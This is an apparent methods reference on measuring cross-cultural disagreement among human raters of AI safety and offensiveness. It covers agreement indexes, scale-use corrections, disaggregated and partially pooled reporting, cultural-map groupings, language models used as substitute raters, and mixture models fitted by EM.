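Agreement is low everywhere. An index of 1.36 describes a rise from 0.104 to 0.142, and both values are much closer to chance than to consensus, so the index can make regional identity look stronger than it is. The same rise of 0.038 from 0.60 would give an index of only 1.06. The ratio also becomes unstable when agreement across groups is close to zero, which helps explain the index of 2.23 for older people in the Sinosphere. Reports of the index should therefore include both agreement values.

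The Sinosphere's raters agreed with one another as little as they agreed with outsiders, which gives the region an index of 1.00. Their agreement with outsiders was significantly lower than shuffled labels would produce, so the index doesn't mean that they saw offence as everyone else did. China's scores were unusually low, so the region may be a poor way to group raters.

*D3CODE* sorted participants into six clusters by their answers to the questionnaire on moral concerns. One of these moral clusters has the highest index of any region or cluster in the paper, but it was the only cluster significantly above 1, while six of the eight regions were. The paper is also unclear about what the cluster's members believe. The text describes them as scoring low on every value, but a figure caption lists the cluster both among those that agreed more with the moral statements and among those that agreed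 less.

Opposite patterns in subgroups can cancel out when the subgroups are combined. In the American chatbot ratings of DICES-350, White raters as a whole had an index of 0.91, not significantly different from 1, but Prabhakaran and colleagues found 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women. There were only nine White men, and they agreed largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

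Before calculating the index for offensiveness, Prabhakaran and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and above as offensive. Two regions that rank comments identically could then disagree often if raters in one habitually choose higher numbers, and this would look the same in the index as a difference in judgment.

### Separating judgment from scale use

The importance of scale use depends on what the team does with the scores. For example, a company might reject any model with an average harm score of 3 or more.

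| | Country A | Country B, if its raters score one point higher | Country B, if its raters reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Model Y | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

A constant shift leaves X ahead of Y in both countries, but Y fails in country B. A change of order alters both the ranking and which model fails. A team that only wants to rank models can therefore ignore a constant shift, as long as the same mix of raters scores every model. Real shifts are rarely perfectly constant, because an item already rated 5 can't be rated higher.

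One way to examine scale use is to check whether a rater gives higher scores to worse items. Mishra and colleagues call this responsiveness to severity and divide it into two abilities, ordering and discrimination. Ordering means that the share of unsafe items should rise with each score, so that it is larger among items a rater scores 3 than among those scored 2. Discrimination is essentially the chance that an unsafe item gets a higher score than a safe one. Suppose that the unsafe share is 5% among items a rater scores 0, 20% at each of 1, 2 and 3, and 70% among those scored 4. This rater discriminates fairly well, but the choice between 1, 2 and 3 carries no information about whether an item is unsafe.

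True severity can't be observed, so the method uses either labels from trained raters or the ratings of the rest of the crowd as its standard. The choice affects which groups score lowest. For a set of AI-generated images, Mishra and colleagues found that Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores when trained raters supplied the standard, though they discriminated about as well as others. When the rest of the crowd supplied it, Black groups scored lowest on both ordering and discrimination. Low responsiveness can therefore mean that a group uses the scale loosely, or that it uses the scale carefully to express a different view. Mishra and colleagues ask teams not to exclude groups because of low scores, and suggest inspecting the disputed items. They also caution against correcting each rater with a simple shift or stretch, since people's scoring habits are often more complicated.

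Anchoring vignettes, a technique from survey research, address the problem more directly. Every rater scores a few short, fixed descriptions as well as the real items. Suppose one rater gives a mild insult a 2, a serious threat a 4 and a chatbot's answer a 3, while another gives them 3, 5 and 4. Both placed the answer between the insult and the threat, so the analyst records the same judgment for both raters. The method assumes that people everywhere find each vignette equally severe, and that each rater scores the vignettes and the real items in the same way. A vignette about selling marijuana would violate the first assumption because countries disagree widely about it, so one about fraud would be safer.

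A cheaper correction needs no extra questions. Within-rater standardisation replaces each rating with

(rating − the rater's mean) ÷ the rater's standard deviation.

Spanio and colleagues used it on ratings from 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan, who heard AI-generated clips meant to sound sweet, sour, bitter or salty. They rated each clip from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, including the four tastes and emotions such as happiness and fear. The average rating was 2.69 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Japanese listeners chose a 1 or a 5 in 26% of their ratings, while listeners in the other countries did so in almost half. After standardisation, the main difference between countries vanished, but differences in how listeners in each country matched clips to qualities remained almost as large as before. For example, listeners in Italy and Japan mostly called the roughest clips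 sour, while Argentines called them bitter.

The gap between countries disappears after standardisation, but this is weak evidence about its cause. Standardisation gives every rater a mean of zero, so every country's mean becomes zero too, whatever caused the original gap. Spanio and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes differences in level by design, yet they conclude from the result that most of the gap came from scale use. The raw ratings are better evidence. Japanese listeners gave higher scores to both positive and negative emotions, which looks more like a habit of giving high scores than like hearing happier or sadder music.

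Harm ratings rarely let a team check whether raters simply favour high scores, because a high score means more harm on every question. If people in one country truly find a chatbot more harmful on every item, standardising the scores removes that difference. Standardising also misleads when raters see different items, because it makes a batch of terrible responses look average. A team could add a few questions that run the other way, such as how acceptable each response is. Someone who rates the same responses as both very harmful and very acceptable probably tends to give high scores whatever the question.

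### Translation and comprehension

Raters may also disagree because they read the questions in different languages. Spanio and colleagues used Italian, Japanese and Spanish questionnaires, so part of the split between sour and bitter could come from how the words were translated. Using one language for everyone removes that problem but limits the study to people who read that language well. *D3CODE* used English comments and let participants answer "I do not understand this message."

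Raters in Oceania, North America and Western Europe chose "don't understand" most often, for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Australians and Americans probably don't understand English comments less well than people in China do. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or quicker to notice missing context. A low rate of "don't understand" answers is therefore poor evidence of comprehension, and asking raters to explain a few items in their own words would be a better test. *D3CODE* left these answers out of its later analyses, which removed more ratings from some regions than from others.

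### One shared truth or several

If a difference survives all these checks, one group may be wrong about something that has a right answer, or the groups may hold different views that are each coherent. Chew and colleagues propose a way to gather evidence on which is true, and they tried it on a language task. Four people decided whether one sentence follows from another for 500 pairs of sentences and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged the collected labels and reasons without knowing who had written them.

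The analysis models the chance that a judge accepts a label. On the scale of log-odds, it is

base + labeller effect + judge effect + item effect + labeller-judge pair effect.

If items account for most of the variance, some items are hard for everybody, and it is reasonable to assume a single shared truth. Large effects for particular labellers or pairs suggest that people have their own stable interpretations and that some of them think alike. Chew and colleagues report variances of 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers, and conclude that a model with several individual truths describes the task better than one with a single shared truth.

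The evidence is mixed. The item variance is four times the pair variance, and the judge variance may only show that some judges were stricter than others. The 16 pairs also include each person judging their own labels, which would inflate the pair effect if people accept their own labels more readily. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. With only four participants, the study is best read as a demonstration of the method.

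A project across countries could extend the model with an effect for whether the labeller and the judge come from the same country. If Brazilians and Indians each accept reasons from their own country more often than the other group does, the two countries probably have different standards. If both groups accept the Brazilian reasons once they have read them, the Indian raters may simply have lacked some local knowledge.

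### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Experts can disagree systematically too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session practising with the same rubric, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Differences between the answers accounted for only 27% of the variance in the ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers to people with attention-deficit disorder.

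Much of the disagreement ran in one direction, whereas random errors would have pushed the scores both ways. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on whether an answer made the limits of an AI clear. A averaged 3.82 on that question, while C averaged 2.13 and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers.

For this quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, below the level expected by chance. A constant difference in strictness is a simpler explanation than the one Jafari and colleagues give, which is that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. Alpha compares disagreement about the same answer with disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Some of those random pairs come from the same person, so a difference in strictness doesn't affect them. If one rater is always much stricter, disagreement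 about the same answer is larger than the random benchmark, even if all the raters rank the answers in the same order. Another measure of reliability, which allows for differences in strictness, was slightly positive at 0.09. This suggests that the psychiatrists agreed little on how to rank the answers, but there is no sign that they ranked them in opposite orders.

The direction of a scale can also cause confusion. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treat C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm as showing that C saw more danger. If 5 was the best score for those two qualities as well, the high scores would mean that C saw less danger.

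Interviews explained the gap better than the statistics could. C gave a high score for clear limits only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that averaging can't resolve. A rubric that specified whether the reminder was required would probably have brought the scores much closer, but someone would still have had to make that decision. Because only one rater held each standard, the study can't show whether either view is typical of a profession, a culture or a country.

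## Reporting results by group

When several people in each country have rated the same items, a team can report each country's results separately instead of pooling the ratings. AI researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. The team defines the groups, or strata, in advance by country, language, age or another characteristic. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that this involves many choices, some of which change the results.

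### Deciding before the ratings arrive

The team should write down its strata before anyone looks at the ratings. Twenty countries form 190 pairs, so even if no two countries differed, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ in tests at the 5% level. A team that picks its strata after seeing the scores will tend to pick countries from those pairs. Good candidates for strata are the countries where the product will launch and characteristics that mattered in earlier studies, such as the age groups in HUMAINE.

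The team also needs a minimum cell size, the smallest number of raters for which it will publish a group's result. A calculation made for this reference shows that a group needs at least six random raters before any range of their ratings can serve as a 95% interval for the wider population's median on a single item. The widest range, from the lowest rating to the highest, misses that median only if every rating falls on the same side of it. For n raters, this range therefore contains the median at least 1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ of the time, which is 75% for three raters, 94% for five and 97% for six. With 30 raters, the 95% interval runs from the 10th rating in sorted order to the 21st, which is usually narrow enough to be useful.

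Many projects fall below this limit. *CuBEs* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave in different cultural settings, recruited five raters in each of 12 countries and looked for the automated judge that agreed most often with the human majority. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its automated judges against one person in each of seven countries. Having each rater score more items would make these averages steadier, but they would still reflect how strict those one or five people are.

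In an invented example, 98 people in three countries rate the same chatbot response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

| Group | Raters | Median | 95% interval for the median | Chose 1 or 2 | Chose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 73% | 10% |
| Country B | 30 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Country C | 8 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 38% | 38% |
| Pool | 98 | 2 | | 54% | 27% |

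The pooled median is 2, the same as country A's. Country B is the worst-off group. Its median is two points higher than A's, and the two intervals do not overlap. Country C's interval covers the whole scale, so the team knows almost nothing about opinion there. The last two columns show how ratings were spread within each country. In country B, one person in five found the response nearly harmless.

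### Why the worst-off group looks worse than it is

Teams with many groups often summarise them by the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. On average, this overstates the true gap, because chance is part of why those groups came out highest and lowest. Suppose that raters in every country have the same average opinion, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and that each country has 25 raters. A calculation made for this reference gives an expected gap between the highest and lowest country averages of 0.27 points with two countries, 0.56 with five and 0.90 with 20. With 20 countries, the lowest one will appear to be about 0.45 points below average, even though its raters have the same average opinion as those elsewhere.

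Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for the accuracy of classifiers, and the arithmetic is the same for average ratings. They found that all six of the summaries they examined exaggerate differences between groups. The variance is the easiest to correct:

variance between groups = variance of the observed group averages − average squared standard error.

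With 25 raters per country, the squared standard error of each country's average is 1.2² ÷ 25 = 0.058. If the observed averages have a variance of 0.10, the corrected variance is 0.10 − 0.058 = 0.042, so more than half of the apparent variation between countries is sampling error.

Uncertainty intervals need a correction too. They are often calculated with the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result. The data already contain sampling error, and redrawing adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained zero, even when they applied the formula above to each new sample. When they also subtracted the extra error from redrawing, the interval contained zero more than 99% of the time.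 They then checked an income classifier on American census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its ability to identify high earners differed by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Partial pooling

According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), analysts tend to leave small groups out of reports or merge them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. Partial pooling keeps the small groups but pulls their estimates towards the overall average, as a multilevel model does with estimates for individual raters.

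Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a model from survey statistics in which the weight on a group's own average is

variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + squared standard error of the group's average).

The rest of the weight goes to the model's prediction for the group, which in the simplest version is the average over all groups. In the invented example below, the overall average is 2.4, the variance between countries is 0.09, and individual ratings again have a standard deviation of 1.2.

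| Raters in the country | Country's own average | Weight on it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 86% | 3.09 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 38% | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 20% | 2.56 |

The three countries gave the same average, but the model gives far more weight to the average from the country with 100 raters. This usually reduces error across all the countries, but it can hide a real difference in a country with few raters. If the company investigates any country whose partially pooled estimate is 3 or more, a country with four raters would need an average of its own of at least 5.4, which is impossible on a five-point scale. A report should therefore show each group's own average next to the partially pooled estimate.

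Kawano and colleagues found that pooling alone barely helped when they estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task. Most of the improvement came from better predictions for each group, based on information such as the share of earlier models that had answered the same questions correctly. They also used a tenth of the ratings in PRISM to estimate average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. Adding an automated judge's scores and details such as answer length reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5 on the 100-point scale. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7. These groups were not countries, so the gain may be larger or smaller for countries. A team would need something that predicts local opinion, such as results from an earlier round of ratings.

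### Weighting to a population

A team may still need one number for a whole population, such as a product's users in 20 countries. It can weight each stratum by its share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Eckman and colleagues recommend that teams use social science research to find which characteristics affect people's ratings and their willingness to take part. The team then asks raters about those characteristics and takes the population figures from a census or a good survey.

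Large weights make the result less precise. Suppose country A has 60% of the users but supplied 20 raters, and country B has 40% and supplied 80. Each rater in A gets a weight of 3 and each rater in B a weight of 0.5. The standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 100² ÷ 200 = 50. The weighted average is about as precise as one from 50 raters with equal weights, though the team paid 100.

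Weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for weighting are related to the ratings and raters report them truthfully. It also assumes that the raters in a stratum resemble everyone else in it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) observes that crowd workers do not represent even the regions where platforms recruit them. If a project's Indian raters are mostly young graduates who read English, giving them India's full population weight increases the influence of young graduates without adding the views of other Indians.

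The problem is worse when selection depends on the ratings themselves. In another test on PRISM, Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Researchers cannot detect this kind of selection from the ratings alone, so Kawano and colleagues recommend random samples in which every unit has a known chance of inclusion.

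### What stands in for culture

Safety datasets do not record which culture raters identify with, so analysts use country of birth, residence or nationality, or the country where a person has lived longest. Each can misclassify people. Someone who moved from Lagos to London last year and someone who moved as a baby both count as British by residence and Nigerian by birth. Language is a poor substitute because very different societies can share one language. *XL-SafetyBench* required native fluency, at least 15 years in the country and a university degree. These requirements make local knowledge more likely, but the degree requirement excludes most people in many countries.

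Saakyan and colleagues, whose regressions linked cultural zones to safety ratings, also prefer longest residence or birth to current residence, but their evidence in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* is thin. They compared the options by AIC, a measure of how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, where lower is better. For PRISM, zones based on birth scored 59,498.5 and zones based on residence 59,501.6, a difference too small to show which is better. For NLPositionality, longest residence scored slightly better than current residence, but a model without cultural information scored better than both. Asking raters for birth, current residence and longest residence takes little effort and lets the team check whether its results depend on the choice.

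Samples from single countries are often too small to serve as strata, so some analysts group countries with the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map uses ten survey measures, which cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, attitudes to homosexuality and abortion, and two indexes of broader priorities. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes how analysts average each country's answers, put them on a common scale and find the two combinations of measures that best separate the countries. These combinations become the map's axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

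Using the map, a team can choose and justify its country groups before seeing any ratings. The map can also group countries that are far apart geographically, such as the Philippines and the countries of Latin America. Its two axes capture more than 70% of the variation between countries on the survey questions, but this figure is based on national averages and doesn't measure how well the map predicts a person's view of a chatbot's answer. None of the ten measures concerns insults, dangerous instructions or jokes.

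Quadrants, which divide the map at zero on each axis, lose more detail. Two nearly identical countries can fall on either side of a line, while Confucian and Orthodox European countries can share a quadrant despite large differences. Grouping by the map also excludes raters from countries that have no position on it. Saakyan and colleagues' analysis was meant to include more cultures, but they had to leave out PRISM raters born in Afghanistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Sudan and several other countries for this reason.

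Critics cited in *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) call such maps reductionist because they treat each nation as culturally uniform. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes movement towards secular and self-expression values as moral progress. A team can use the groupings without accepting that judgment, but it should not judge how good raters' standards are by the quadrant their country falls in.

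### Items that only one quadrant finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues used the quadrants to look for culturally sensitive items, meaning items that exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. They converted ratings to "safe" or "unsafe" and included a quadrant only if at least three of its raters had scored the item. Where the data allowed, they also excluded quadrants whose raters were all of the same gender, age group or ethnicity.

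For each quadrant, they estimated H, the probability that a majority of the people it represents would call the item unsafe. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of "unsafe" opinion from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updates it with the votes. If k of n raters vote "unsafe", H equals the chance of getting at most k heads in n + 1 flips of a fair coin. The score for quadrant q is then

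S = H for quadrant q × (1 − H) for every other quadrant with enough raters.

One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters in the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, and none of the eight in the secular, self-expression quadrant did. H is 63/64, or 0.984, for the first group and 1/512, or 0.002, for the second. If only these two quadrants count, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

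Saakyan and colleagues flagged items with a score above 0.5 and also tried stricter cut-offs.

| Dataset | Items checked | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% |
| *D3CODE* | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Eight-country severity survey | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
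| Average of the six | | 10.5% | 3.4% |

They conclude that a team without raters from all quadrants could miss about 10% of unsafe items. But the percentages are shares of all the items they checked, including safe ones, so they don't measure what share of unsafe items the team would miss. Recruiting raters from the missing quadrant may also not be enough. In the Catholic Church example, only five of the 13 raters called the comment offensive, so a pooled majority vote would have labelled it harmless even with both quadrants present. The team would have had to look at the groups separately.

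The definition also leaves out some disagreements. If two quadrants find an item unsafe and two find it safe, the method does not flag it. Some flags may also reflect a quadrant's general strictness. For most scales, Saakyan and colleagues counted every rating above the lowest as unsafe. By this standard, the majority in the traditional, survival quadrant found about 60% of comments unsafe in the part of *D3CODE* that they used for training, compared with 37% in the secular, survival quadrant. A stricter quadrant will often be the only one to object, even if all four rank the comments in the same order.

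### How many flags would chance produce?

The paper varies the cut-offs but does not report how many items the method would flag if views did not differ between the quadrants. The baseline below was calculated for this report.

Suppose two groups of three raters each vote, and every rater has a 50% chance of voting "unsafe". The six votes can then fall in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. The values of H for zero, one, two and three unsafe votes in a group are 0.06, 0.31, 0.69 and 0.94. If one group casts three unsafe votes and the other casts none, the split scores 0.88. Splits of three to one and two to none both score 0.64, and a split of two to one scores 0.47. At a cut-off of 0.5, the method therefore flags 14 of the 64 outcomes (22%). At 0.7, it flags only two (3%), those in which one group is unanimous for "unsafe" and the other for "safe".

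The next table shows the same calculation at a cut-off of 0.5, for larger groups and for items that fewer people find unsafe. The two groups always have the same true opinion, so every flag is a false alarm.

| Raters in each group | 50% chance of "unsafe" | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 17% | 11% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 19% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 28% | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 31% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

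More raters reduce false alarms when most people agree that an item is safe, but not when opinion is evenly divided. The method classifies each group by which side of 50% it falls on, so when the true share is exactly 50%, chance in sampling determines the result. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, two groups of ten with evenly divided opinion still produce a false alarm 10% of the time.

The baseline for a real dataset depends on the number of groups, their sizes and the items. CREHate has five countries with five raters each, and three of the countries share a quadrant, so the groups have 15, 5 and 5 raters. If every rater has the same chance of voting "unsafe", the false alarm rate is 2% when that chance is 10%, 15% when it is 30%, and 9% when it is 50%. Averaging over the range of posts that Saakyan and colleagues estimated for CREHate gives roughly 5%. Chance could therefore account for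 nearly half of the 11.1% of posts that the method flagged.

The evidence from DICES-990 is stronger. It has about 52 ratings per conversation, divided between India and the United States, and in each country the majority called fewer than a quarter of the conversations unsafe. With groups this large, chance should produce few flags except on conversations that divide opinion almost evenly. Only the Indian group found the conversation unsafe in 107 cases, and only the American group did in 23, whereas false alarms between groups of similar size and opinion would split about evenly. The two panels clearly differed, but it is less clear that culture was the reason, because a strict panel from one recruitment platform would produce the same pattern.

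Any team using this score can find its own baseline by shuffling the quadrant labels among the raters, as in a permutation test, and counting the flagged items again. If the score flags 11% of items with the real labels and 5% with the shuffled ones, only the 6-point difference needs explaining.

### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting enough people in every group is expensive, so some teams ask a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict if raters from each quadrant of the cultural map would find an item unsafe, using items from CREHate, DICES-990 and D3CODE. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B on human ratings. They gave GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash a description of the map and told them to imitate raters from each quadrant.

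All four models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe" on CREHate and DICES-990, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that such models should not replace human raters. The models were small, and larger ones may do better. The test was also hard to pass because some of the human answers were majority votes among as few as three people. Such votes are unreliable, so even a model with perfect knowledge of the quadrant would sometimes be marked wrong.

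*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five automated judges with members of five African communities who rated how well AI-written stories fitted their culture. Agreement was excellent for the Luo, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.89, and moderate for the Kikuyu, at 0.50 to 0.64. For the AmaXhosa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this result. A judge that works well on average, or in the communities where a team tested it, can therefore fail in another.

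Language models used in place of human raters also produce too little variety. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that language models gave nearly identical answers when they imitated members of a cultural group, and misrepresented even European Americans, whom psychologists have studied extensively. Ratings from fifty copies of such a model would vary very little, making the group's median look more precise than it is.

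A model's position on the cultural map does not show whose views it can supply. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the map's questions in different wordings and compared the variation in each model's answers with the differences between models. In 42% of cases, the variation within one model was at least as large as the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, so it could not be placed on the map. The 42% figure is partly due to the models being similar to one another, which makes any variation within a model look large by comparison. That similarity does not affect the shifts caused by tone.

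Saakyan and colleagues found a more modest use for language models in picking items for people in several quadrants to rate. They trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish culturally sensitive comments in *D3CODE* from ones that all quadrants found safe. On F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Marking every comment as sensitive would have scored 0.67, and only Gemma beat that by a statistically significant margin. Half of the test comments were sensitive, compared with about 11% in the full dataset, and the trained models did not work reliably on other datasets. Using a model this way could still save money if a team checks a random sample of the items it passes over, since the team won't otherwise know what the model misses.

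### Averages are not people

Reporting results by group can lead readers to apply a group's average to its individual members, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. *Cultures and Persons* notes that national scores on cultural dimensions come from individuals' answers but do not represent individuals. A pattern between countries may not exist within them, or vice versa. For example, Davani and colleagues found a link between moral concern and offensiveness ratings that held between individuals but not clearly between countries.

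A company that builds this fallacy into a product stereotypes its users. If Egyptian raters are stricter about sexual language on average, a chatbot that therefore withholds medical information from everyone in Egypt applies that average to each user. *Expressing Social Emotions* warns that readers could turn its findings about cultural groups into rules for how AI systems should treat people from those groups. Publishing the spread next to each median makes the results harder to misread in this way.

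Finer strata describe people more precisely, but each contains fewer raters. Twenty countries, three age groups, two genders and four ethnic groups make 480 cells, so 1,000 raters would average about two per cell. Results from cells that small are mostly noise, and anyone who knows that a colleague took part might be able to identify that person's ratings. Eckman and colleagues point out that even releasing the weights can raise confidentiality concerns, because teams calculate them from raters' personal characteristics. A team can publish results for broad groups and give researchers access to the detailed data under an agreement.

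People within a country also disagree. In surveys of what people associate with particular values, *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that answers usually varied more within countries than between them, and concluded that culture should not be equated with nationality. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of 76 countries, measures variation within each country separately from differences between national averages. If half of a country's raters choose 1 and the other half choose 5, the national median hides as much disagreement as the global one did. The split may follow religion, region or something the team never asked about.

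## Finding groups that nobody labelled

A team can report results by country only if it has recorded each rater's country. If raters divide along a line the team never asked about, such as religion or experience of online abuse, the team has to infer the groups from the ratings themselves. A mixture model does this by assuming that raters belong to a few latent groups, not defined in advance, whose members tend to answer alike. It then estimates each group's size, its typical answer to each item and the probability that a given rater belongs to it.

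### Why each rater must judge several items

In an invented example, half of the raters are strict and half are lenient. On some borderline chatbot answers, a strict rater votes "unsafe" with probability 0.9 and a lenient rater with probability 0.1, so 50% of the pool votes "unsafe" on each of these answers. The result would be the same if there were no groups and every rater voted "unsafe" with probability 0.5, so nobody could detect the split from one answer alone.

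The split shows up when the same people judge a second item. A strict rater marks both items unsafe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a lenient rater does so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average of these two probabilities is 0.41.

| Votes on two items | Two groups | Every rater at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 41% | 25% |
| One of each | 18% | 50% |
| Both safe | 41% | 25% |

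A rater's votes also indicate their group. By Bayes' rule, a rater who casts one unsafe vote is in the strict group with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Three unsafe votes raise this to 0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.999. Two unsafe votes and one safe vote give 0.9 again, because the safe vote cancels one of the unsafe votes.

Real groups are rarely so distinct. The next table, calculated for this reference, gives the share of raters an analyst would put in the wrong group even with the best possible guesses and exact knowledge of both groups' voting habits.

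| Groups' chances of voting "unsafe" | 1 item | 3 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% |

With chances of 0.6 and 0.4, about 10% of raters would still be assigned to the wrong group after scoring 40 items, as each *D3CODE* participant did.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of the problem for anonymous votes between two answers. A 50/50 result could come from a population in which everyone is wavering, from one with two camps of fixed and opposite views, or from one in which everyone finds the answers equally good and picks at random because the form has no option for a tie. Offering that option reveals the ties.

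To detect lasting disagreement, a team can ask some raters the same question twice. If votes count as +1 and −1, and persistent disagreement is the variance between raters' own average votes, then

persistent disagreement ÷ 2 = how often two different raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with himself or herself.

In the example, two random raters disagree 50% of the time, while the same rater asked twice gives different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The difference is 0.32, so persistent disagreement is 0.64 on a scale that runs to 1. The formula assumes that raters don't remember and repeat their first answer. It also can't show that groups exist, since persistent disagreement would be just as high if every rater had a settled but personal view.

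### One right answer or several

The classic statistical model of rater disagreement, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, has no groups with their own answers. Every item has one true category that nobody observes, and every rater has personal error rates, such as a 5% chance of calling a harmful item safe. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed votes, is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₜ p(t) ∏ⱼ P(vote of rater j on item i | truth t, rater j).

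Here ∏ multiplies over items i or raters j, Σ adds over the possible truths t, and p(t) is the share of items with truth t. In a mixture model with latent groups g of size w(g), the likelihood is

L = ∏ⱼ Σ_g w(g) ∏ᵢ P(vote of rater j on item i | group g, item i).

The first formula sums over the possible true answers for each item, and the second sums over the groups each rater might belong to. In the second, each group has its own answers, so groups can disagree without any of them being wrong.

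The choice matters most for minorities. Suppose 60 raters hold one view of some disputed items and 40 hold the opposite. A Dawid-Skene model will usually treat the 60 as accurate and the 40 as nearly always wrong. If it estimates that a rater is right only 10% of the time, an "unsafe" vote from that rater counts as nine-to-one evidence that the item is safe. The minority's votes then strengthen the majority's verdict, and the model can assign near certainty to a verdict that only 60 of the 100 raters gave. This is useful if the 40 misread the instructions, but badly misleading if they hold different values.

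Some later models kept the assumption of a single true label but added groups of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2014 that sorts online workers into communities of people who make similar mistakes, to estimate the workers' reliability and the true labels.

### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting a mixture model involves a circular problem. An analyst who knew which group each rater belonged to could easily calculate the groups' answers, and one who knew the answers could easily assign the raters. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

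1. In the expectation step, it uses the current estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each group.
2. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates the groups. A group's size becomes the average of its membership probabilities. Its chance of voting "unsafe" on an item becomes the share of unsafe votes, with each rater counted in proportion to the probability of membership.

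The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood. Dawid and Skene used the same procedure, but with the items' true categories as the unknowns.

In an invented example, 1,000 raters judge three items. Of these raters, 365 call all three items unsafe, 135 call two unsafe, 135 call one unsafe and 365 call none unsafe. To keep the arithmetic short, each group's probability of voting "unsafe" is the same for all three items. The analyst starts with two groups of equal size and guesses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

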